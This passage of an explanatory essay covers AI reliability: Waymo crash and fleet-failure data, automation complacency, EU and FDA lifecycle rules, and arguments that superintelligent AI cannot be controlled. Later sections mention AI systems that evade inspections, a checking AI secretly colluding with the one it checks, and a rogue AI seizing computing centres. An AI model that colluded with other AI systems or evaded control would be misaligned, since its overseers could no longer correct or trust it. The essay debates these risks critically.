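The kinds of crash that Waymo avoids are some evidence against the critics. Emergency braking is best known for preventing a car from hitting the one in front. Injury crashes of that kind, including those in which another driver hits the Waymo car from behind, fell by only 48%. Crashes between vehicles at intersections fell by 96%, which accounts for nearly half of the injury crashes that Waymo says it avoided. Emergency braking can also help at intersections, but it is unlikely to explain most of the difference.

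A city also has to consider how people would otherwise travel. If driverless taxis replace trips in ordinary cars, the average driver is a reasonable standard. If they mostly replace buses, which are much safer per passenger mile than cars, injuries could rise even though the taxis crash less often than human drivers. Similarly, the pneumonia classifier may be worse than the radiologists at a large hospital and still save lives at a clinic where nobody could otherwise read the X-rays.

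### When a whole fleet fails at once

Identical self-driving cars can all make the same mistake at once, while human drivers make theirs at different times. During a blackout in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo cars stalled at traffic lights that had lost power. People had to retrieve at least 63 of the cars manually, and one emergency vehicle was delayed by 40 minutes, according to HeadTopics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix* (2026), a news aggregator's summary.

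An average failure rate doesn't show whether failures happen together. If 4,000 cars each have a 1 in 4,000 chance of stalling on any day and they stall independently, one car stalls per day on average, which a city can easily tow. The chance that more than five stall on the same day is less than 0.1%. If a single cause stalls them all, the failure rate per car is the same, but all 4,000 block the streets at once, about every eleven years on average.

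Operators can reduce the risk by trying an update on a few cars first or keeping two software versions in service. These precautions protect against a fault in a new release, but both versions may respond badly to a blackout. Running the same software on every car also lets operators make corrections quickly. Waymo gave all 3,791 vehicles in its flood recall an interim update on the day of the incident.

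### Why success makes people watch less closely

Many systems rely on a person to catch their mistakes, and people are worse at this when mistakes are rare. In an experiment that Raja Parasuraman and colleagues published in 1993, volunteers did two simulated flying tasks by hand while an automatic system monitored the engine. They noticed about a third of the automation's failures when its reliability stayed constant and about 82% when it kept changing.

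People miss rare targets more often, even without automation. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported in 2005 that people searching cluttered images missed about 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did.

Experts can also trust a machine too much. In a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists assessed mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first suggestions were all correct, and later the researchers mixed in wrong ones. The most experienced radiologists were right about 82% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80% and 20%.

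These experiments were too short to show how years of reliable operation would affect a supervisor's performance. They suggest that early performance doesn't predict later performance well, especially if the system improves. IIHS describes a similar problem in cars that steer themselves but need an alert driver, where monotony reduces attention and many drivers trust the technology too much.

Better automation can still leave patients safer. Say the pneumonia classifier makes a dangerous error on one image in 1,000 and a radiologist catches 90% of these, so that one in 10,000 reaches a patient. A new model errs on one image in 10,000, but the radiologist becomes less attentive and catches only half. One error in 20,000 images now gets through, so patients are twice as safe, though not ten times. The danger comes when conditions change. If a new scanner raises the model's error rate to one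 in 100, the inattentive radiologist lets through one error in 200 images, five times as many as an attentive one would. (These figures are invented.)

Airports keep security staff alert by inserting fake images of weapons into the scans they check, and a hospital could do the same with X-rays whose diagnosis it knows. Parasuraman's group also found that people monitored automation better after doing the task by hand for ten minutes. Driverless cars have the same problem because they still rely on people for help. HeadTopics reported that in January 2026 a Waymo car that had stopped behind a school bus drove on after a remote worker wrongly told it that no children were there.

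### Rules for a system's whole life

Lawmakers have begun to require companies to look after AI systems for as long as people use them. Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems to stay accurate and robust throughout their life, with backups or fail-safe plans if necessary. If a system keeps learning in use, providers must also limit the risk that its own outputs distort what it learns. Article 72 requires them to follow a written plan for collecting and analysing data on how each high-risk system performs throughout its life.

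Companies do not have to comply with these articles yet. The original deadline was August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed it, as *The National Law Review* reported that month. The deadline is now 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, such as deciding which emergency patients to treat first, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the EU's product-safety laws. Cars and aircraft mostly have separate rules.

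The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a procedure for medical AI that manufacturers expect to change. Since December 2022, the law has allowed a manufacturer to include a "predetermined change control plan" in its application for a device. The plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and their risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

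A plan for the pneumonia classifier might allow its developers to retrain it for new scanners if each version passes a test on 3,000 X-rays with known diagnoses. If a version fails, the hospital keeps the old one. The test would still have about a 37% chance of missing a new kind of error that affects one image in 3,000, so the hospital would have to monitor each version in use. The plan would not let the developers extend a classifier for adults to children. That would change its intended use, so they would have to apply to the FDA again.

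## Does the argument change when one failure cannot be undone?

A hospital can restore the old version of its classifier if a retrained one does badly, and engineers can repair the rest of a fleet after one aircraft crashes. In both cases, people can still learn from the failure. Some researchers argue that a very powerful AI could kill everyone or take control permanently, leaving nobody able to investigate or repair anything.

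Bishop's fleet calculation allowed for several failures because each one gave engineers a chance to repair the fault. If the first failure is final, no repair follows, so only the chance of having no failure at all matters. At a risk of 1% a year, society would face about one recoverable failure per century on average and could pay for the damage. A final failure would have a 63% chance of happening within the century, and if it happened, people would also lose everything they would have gained in later years. Halving the annual risk would still reduce that chance to 39%.

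### A perpetual safety machine

In a 2024 interview, Lex Fridman asked Yampolskiy how likely superintelligent AI was to destroy human civilisation within a hundred years. Yampolskiy replied that controlling such a system would be like building a "perpetual safety machine", which he considers impossible, like a perpetual motion machine (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*). He said developers would have to write the most complex program ever without a bug on the first attempt, and keep it bug-free for a century or more.

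Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break down the arguments of guests on that podcast into premises. These are the main ones they found in Yampolskiy's argument, sorted here by what supports them:

| Premise | Support |
|---|---|
| A perpetual motion machine is impossible | Physics |
| Permanent control of superintelligence is like such a machine | Analogy |
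| AI systems will keep improving, modify themselves and encounter malicious people | Forecast |
| A failure that destroys humanity allows no second chance | True by definition |
| Permanent safety requires extremely complex software to stay free of bugs for a century | Comparison with ordinary software |
| Nobody has ever kept complex software free of bugs indefinitely (unstated) | Experience |
| Formal verification can approach certainty but never reach it | Experience with proofs |
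| A system that modifies itself can store code outside itself, so nobody can guarantee its properties | Technical claim |

The law of conservation of energy rules out perpetual motion only for a machine that draws no energy from outside. Nobody has found a similar law for safety, and a safety system can draw on outside help. A clock can run for centuries if somebody winds it every week. People can likewise keep adding checks and making repairs to an AI system, as long as they still control it.

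The forum post *designing for perpetual control* acknowledges that a perpetual motion machine loses energy and stops, whereas a learning machine keeps running but gradually departs from what its designers intended. The post claims that "complex evolutionary dynamics" would defeat engineers' attempts to correct the changes. This claim needs its own evidence, because the analogy provides none. The post also concedes that a machine that learns for ever is an idealisation, and says only that the longer the period, the more closely the problem resembles perpetual control.

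Yampolskiy also argues from the number of decisions a system makes. He told the Lex Fridman Podcast that verification might reach 99.9% but never 100%, so a system making a billion decisions a second for a hundred years would still run into trouble. That is about 3 × 10^18 decisions. If 99.9% is the share of decisions that are safe, the system makes a million unsafe ones every second. But if 99.9% is the probability that the system contains no fatal fault, its chance of getting through the century is at least 99.9%, however many decisions it makes.

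The argument is stronger for a system that rewrites itself, because every new version may introduce a fault. If each rewrite has a one in 1,000 chance of introducing a fatal fault, the chance of getting through 1,000 rewrites without one is 37%. For 10,000 rewrites, it is about one in 22,000. Yampolskiy accepts that engineers can verify small programs whose code stays fixed, so his argument depends mainly on the forecast that powerful systems will keep changing themselves and the assumption that the risk from each change does not shrink.

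Yampolskiy (2020) concludes in *On Controllability of AI* that developers can build "Safer AI" but never completely safe AI, and that "there is no such thing as partial safety" when humanity's existence is at stake. Yet a 1% chance of extinction is much better than a 50% chance. He may mean that nobody should accept either, but that judgement about acceptable risk doesn't show that disaster is certain.

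The same paper quotes an objection from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who is also very worried about extinction. Yudkowsky points out that a claim of impossibility covers every method anyone will ever think of, so a single working method would refute it. He adds that proving something impossible is different from saying "I can't see any way to do that." Yampolskiy aims for a proof, but in Info-Tech Research Group's *Our Guest Roman Yampolskiy Discusses*, he bases his near-certainty on two claims: that superintelligence is probably only years away, and that "we have no idea" how to control it. Those are reasons for alarm, but they describe the current state of knowledge and don't prove that control is impossible.

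Yann LeCun, the critic of language models, was also a guest on Fridman's podcast and expects AI to remain manageable. Koçak and colleagues find that he and Yampolskiy both regard extinction as unacceptable. The two men disagree about whether AI will become powerful gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, whether many good AI systems could make a catastrophe recoverable, and whether society's past success in developing countermeasures is relevant to a failure that allows no recovery. Most other disagreements about extinction on the podcast were also about causes or forecasts, which accounted for about 40% and 26% of the basic disagreements, compared with 11% for values. These figures are approximate because language models classified the interviews.

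### Machines that need a different environment

Forrest Landry, a systems theorist and philosopher, proposes a process that would make control fail. Remmelt Ellen has explained his argument on AI safety forums. It concerns machinery that keeps learning and no longer needs people to run it, maintain it or make its parts. A fully automated economy would count. The argument has six steps:

1. The machinery needs conditions that people cannot survive. Making computer chips, for example, involves extreme temperatures and toxic chemicals.
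2. The machinery changes over time, because it learns and because its replacement parts are never perfect copies.
3. Some changes affect the surroundings in ways that help the changed parts last longer or multiply.
4. Those parts become more common, as in natural selection, even if no machine intends this.
5. A control system can detect and correct only a tiny fraction of the machinery's effects on the world, whereas selection can act on all of them.
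6. Over enough time, the environment therefore becomes suited to the machinery and lethal to people, whatever goals the machinery had at first.

Ellen calls this process substrate-needs convergence and reports Landry's estimate that it would destroy the ecosystem in less than 500 years. He also makes a weaker claim, that nobody could guarantee that the risk of extinction stays below any reasonable limit. He considers this enough reason not to build such machinery.

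One critic in the forum discussions replied that intelligent beings can resist such pressures for generations. Most Hindus in India, for instance, do not eat cows, and the critic argued that a civilisation of machines could have a similarly strong rule against damaging the Earth. Ellen answered that cows and people need nearly the same environment, that a few thousand years is a short time in evolution, and that practically every part of the machinery would have to obey the rule. When the critic suggested that machines could move elsewhere in the solar system, Ellen replied that some would stay because leaving takes a lot of resources.

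Another critic imagined a single AI that controlled the world and wanted people to survive. The critic argued that this AI would notice and prevent the danger, and could build successors that corrected errors so well that their goals never changed. Ellen objected that no system can track all the effects of its own hardware, let alone those of the outside world, and that small errors can grow into large ones.

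With this answer, his argument depends mostly on the fifth step, which is doubtful. A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees without tracking every air molecule. Similarly, an AI might protect people by monitoring a few large-scale quantities, such as temperature and oxygen, and correcting them in time. Even if selection acts on many more effects than control does, control may still be stronger over the effects that matter for people's safety.

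Suppose, using invented figures, that a harmful type of component makes 5% more copies per generation than are needed to replace it. If inspectors remove 10% of them in each generation, their number falls to about 1/290 of its original level after 100 generations. If inspectors remove only 2%, it grows seventeenfold. The outcome depends on the rates, which Landry and Ellen do not estimate. They also reply that selection would favour machinery that escapes or weakens the inspections. But the inspectors can adapt too, and whether they would adapt fast enough is an empirical question. Some of Ellen's readers found the process plausible but thought he had not shown it to be inevitable.

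### The doomed rock climber

Yampolskiy, Landry and Ellen conclude that people should not build such systems. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne conclude in *AI Safety* that safety measures may make things worse if failure is certain. They imagine a climber who is sure to fall. When she is four feet above the ground, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. It would be kinder to refuse, because the chalk would help her climb higher without preventing the fall, and she might then die instead of breaking a few bones.

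They apply the same reasoning to AI with four premises:

1. A safety failure will occur. They define this as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful the AI is expected to be at its first failure, the worse the expected outcome for the world.
3. Safety measures raise the expected power of the AI at its first failure.
4. People should not do something if they expect it to make things worse.

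Say a failure in the first year would kill 10,000 people, and the toll doubles with each year of delay. If the chance of failure is 75% a year, the expected toll of the first failure is 15,000. A safety measure that reduces the chance to 60% a year raises the expected toll to 30,000, because the first failure is now more likely to come in a later and deadlier year. (These figures are invented.)

The argument does not apply to most ordinary safety measures. Sterilising surgical instruments doesn't make them more dangerous over time, and locking a door doesn't create more powerful burglars. Cappelen and colleagues admit that aircraft checklists may have encouraged larger aircraft and therefore deadlier crashes, but they think the benefits of air travel clearly outweigh this.

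They consider three kinds of response. **Optimists** reject the first premise and expect safety measures to prevent failure. Making disasters less frequent is not enough, because it delays the next one and so makes it worse. Safety must improve faster than the danger grows, and Cappelen and colleagues give three reasons to doubt that it will:

- Every safety measure depends on people, regulators or devices that can fail, which limits how reliable it can be.
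- Safety requires precision, but destruction does not. Hitting the central tenth of a dartboard's bullseye can be more than ten times as hard as hitting the bullseye.
- Even if AI strengthens protection and danger equally, their balance will fluctuate. The later danger gets ahead, the worse the disaster.

**Mitigators** accept that a failure will come but try to limit the damage. Cappelen and colleagues reply that these safeguards also depend on fallible people, and that damage is harder to undo than to cause. Anyone can make a ripple in a pond by throwing a stone, but cancelling the ripple takes very fine control. Mitigation could also make the time of failure more variable, which can raise the average death toll. If the toll doubles every year, so that a failure in year n has a toll of 2^n, a failure certain to come in year five has a toll of 32, while one equally likely to come in year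 three or year seven has an average toll of 68.

They concede that some measures would both help the climber and soften her fall. Handles fixed to the rock make her less likely to fall, and she can grab them on the way down. She might then fall from higher up but suffer less, which makes the second premise doubtful. Systems that slow a failing AI and limit what it can damage might have the same advantage.

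Holists argue that the first failure is the wrong thing to count. In one version of this response, a more serious first failure would teach people more. Cappelen and colleagues answer that the same reasoning would then apply to the next climb, and that institutions may learn too slowly to keep up with AI. They have no decisive reply to the view that a sufficiently bad failure would end all climbing, though they consider it somewhat naive. In another version, AI's benefits could outweigh even a final catastrophe. Cappelen and colleagues find this too speculative, because a system that can cure cancer can also create a virus.

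In the version of holism that most damages the argument, a terrorist will attack a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000. Only the village can be saved. Saving it raises the death toll of the first successful attack from 2,000 to 30,000, but reduces the total from 432,000 to 430,000. If AI developers would rebuild after a disaster and continue as before, refusing safety measures would only add early disasters to the later ones. The climber's case seems different because a fall from four feet may end her climb.

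Cappelen and colleagues reply that an attack on the village might lead the town to protect itself, and that AI that looks safe might attract money and bring the final disaster sooner. Both are possible, but the argument then depends on how people would react. An early failure helps only if it makes people more careful and its lessons apply to stronger systems.

### Must the failure come?

Cappelen and colleagues write that nobody can be completely certain of an "AI Armageddon", because a superintelligence might ignore people as people ignore ants. Certainty of 10,000 deaths is a weaker claim, so they do not contradict themselves, but an AI that ignored people might not cause 10,000 deaths either. Without that certainty, the safety measure in the invented example could reduce the expected toll. It would do so if it had more than an even chance of preventing failure altogether, even if it doubled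 the toll whenever it did not work.

The failure might never come if the yearly risk falls fast enough that its sum over all future years stays finite. This requires safety to keep improving faster than new systems add danger. People would also have to learn from near misses and weaker systems, since they cannot learn from the final failure.

If fallible people and devices keep the risk above some minimum, failure eventually becomes certain. But if the risk stayed at a minimum of one in 10,000 a year, the chance of failure over the next 1,000 years would be only about 10%. How large the minimum is therefore matters more to anyone deciding what to build now than whether there is one.

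People could also limit how long they are exposed to the danger. In the example of the doubling toll, the safety measure would be worthwhile if the system ran for only two years, because it would reduce the expected toll from 11,250 to 10,800. Over three years, the measure would raise the expected toll from about 13,100 to 14,600. A time limit helps only if people can still switch the system off when the limit expires, and if nobody else starts a similar system. Yampolskiy would pause development until researchers can show that control is possible, and make the pause permanent if they never can. He doubts that governments could enforce a pause once powerful AI can run on a desktop computer.

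Yampolskiy prefers to keep AI systems weak enough that people would survive a failure. He told the Lex Fridman Podcast that narrow systems could provide most of the benefits people want from AI, and gave the example of a program that predicts protein shapes but cannot play chess. He had earlier described a fixed program that plays noughts and crosses as fully controllable. Keeping systems weak would work only if developers recognise dangerous abilities before a system uses them, companies and governments resist the temptation to build stronger systems, and narrow systems do not become dangerous when people connect many of them.

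AI may also help people find faults, but Yampolskiy sees a catch-22, because people would first need to show that the checking AI was safe. This is less of a problem when answers are easy to check. A powerful AI could search for a proof that a program is safe, and a small, well-tested program could verify each step, so nobody would have to trust the AI that found the proof. But this doesn't help with questions nobody can state precisely, such as whether a plan is good for humanity. An AI that checks another might also share its blind spots or secretly cooperate with it.

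Finding faults also has to outpace the creation of new ones. Suppose each year's changes add ten dangerous faults, and AI then finds and removes 90% of all faults present. About one fault remains at the end of each year. If the number added instead halves every year, the number remaining falls towards zero. Yampolskiy thinks safety research also tends to make AI more capable. For example, if researchers learn to translate a neural network into readable code, the network may become safer to inspect, but the AI may also find it easier to improve itself.

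### Relying on AI for everything

A failure can also become irreversible because people depend too much on the system. The forum post *AI demands unprecedented reliability* argues that people will rely on AI to an unprecedented degree for medicine, electricity, defence and the development of more AI, so it needs to be more reliable than any past technology. Its examples include Ireland's dependence on the potato before blight destroyed the crop. The post rejects optimistic arguments that cover only most situations, because "we are going to see all the situations".

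That last claim is too strong, since no system meets every possible situation in a finite time. But heavy reliance makes any failure more harmful, and it can remove the alternatives that would allow recovery. A hospital with radiologists can switch off a faulty classifier, but if all hospitals have stopped training radiologists, they may have to keep using it.

In a discussion of how much reliability is achievable, one commenter on the post mentioned the usual target of "five nines" for computer servers, which means that they work 99.999% of the time. A server that meets this target can still be down for about five minutes a year. That is excellent if it comes back afterwards, but the figure doesn't measure the chance of a failure from which it never recovers. Another commenter pointed out that self-driving cars had come close to human drivers' rate of about one crash in 100,000 miles. But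 a crash on the road kills a few people at most, and developers have had many crashes to learn from.

A third commenter suggested planning for failure, as the designers of some nuclear reactors do. They build a floor under the reactor, called a core catcher, which is shaped to spread molten fuel into separate masses so that the fuel cannot restart a chain reaction. The core catcher works even if every cooling system has failed. The commenter proposed keeping records of all large computing centres, inspecting the centres, and being ready to disconnect any that a rogue AI system had taken over. This would work only if such a system needed large computing centres, could not hide the heat they give off, and could not stop people from reaching them. The commenter conceded that no plan would help against an AI that could do anything.
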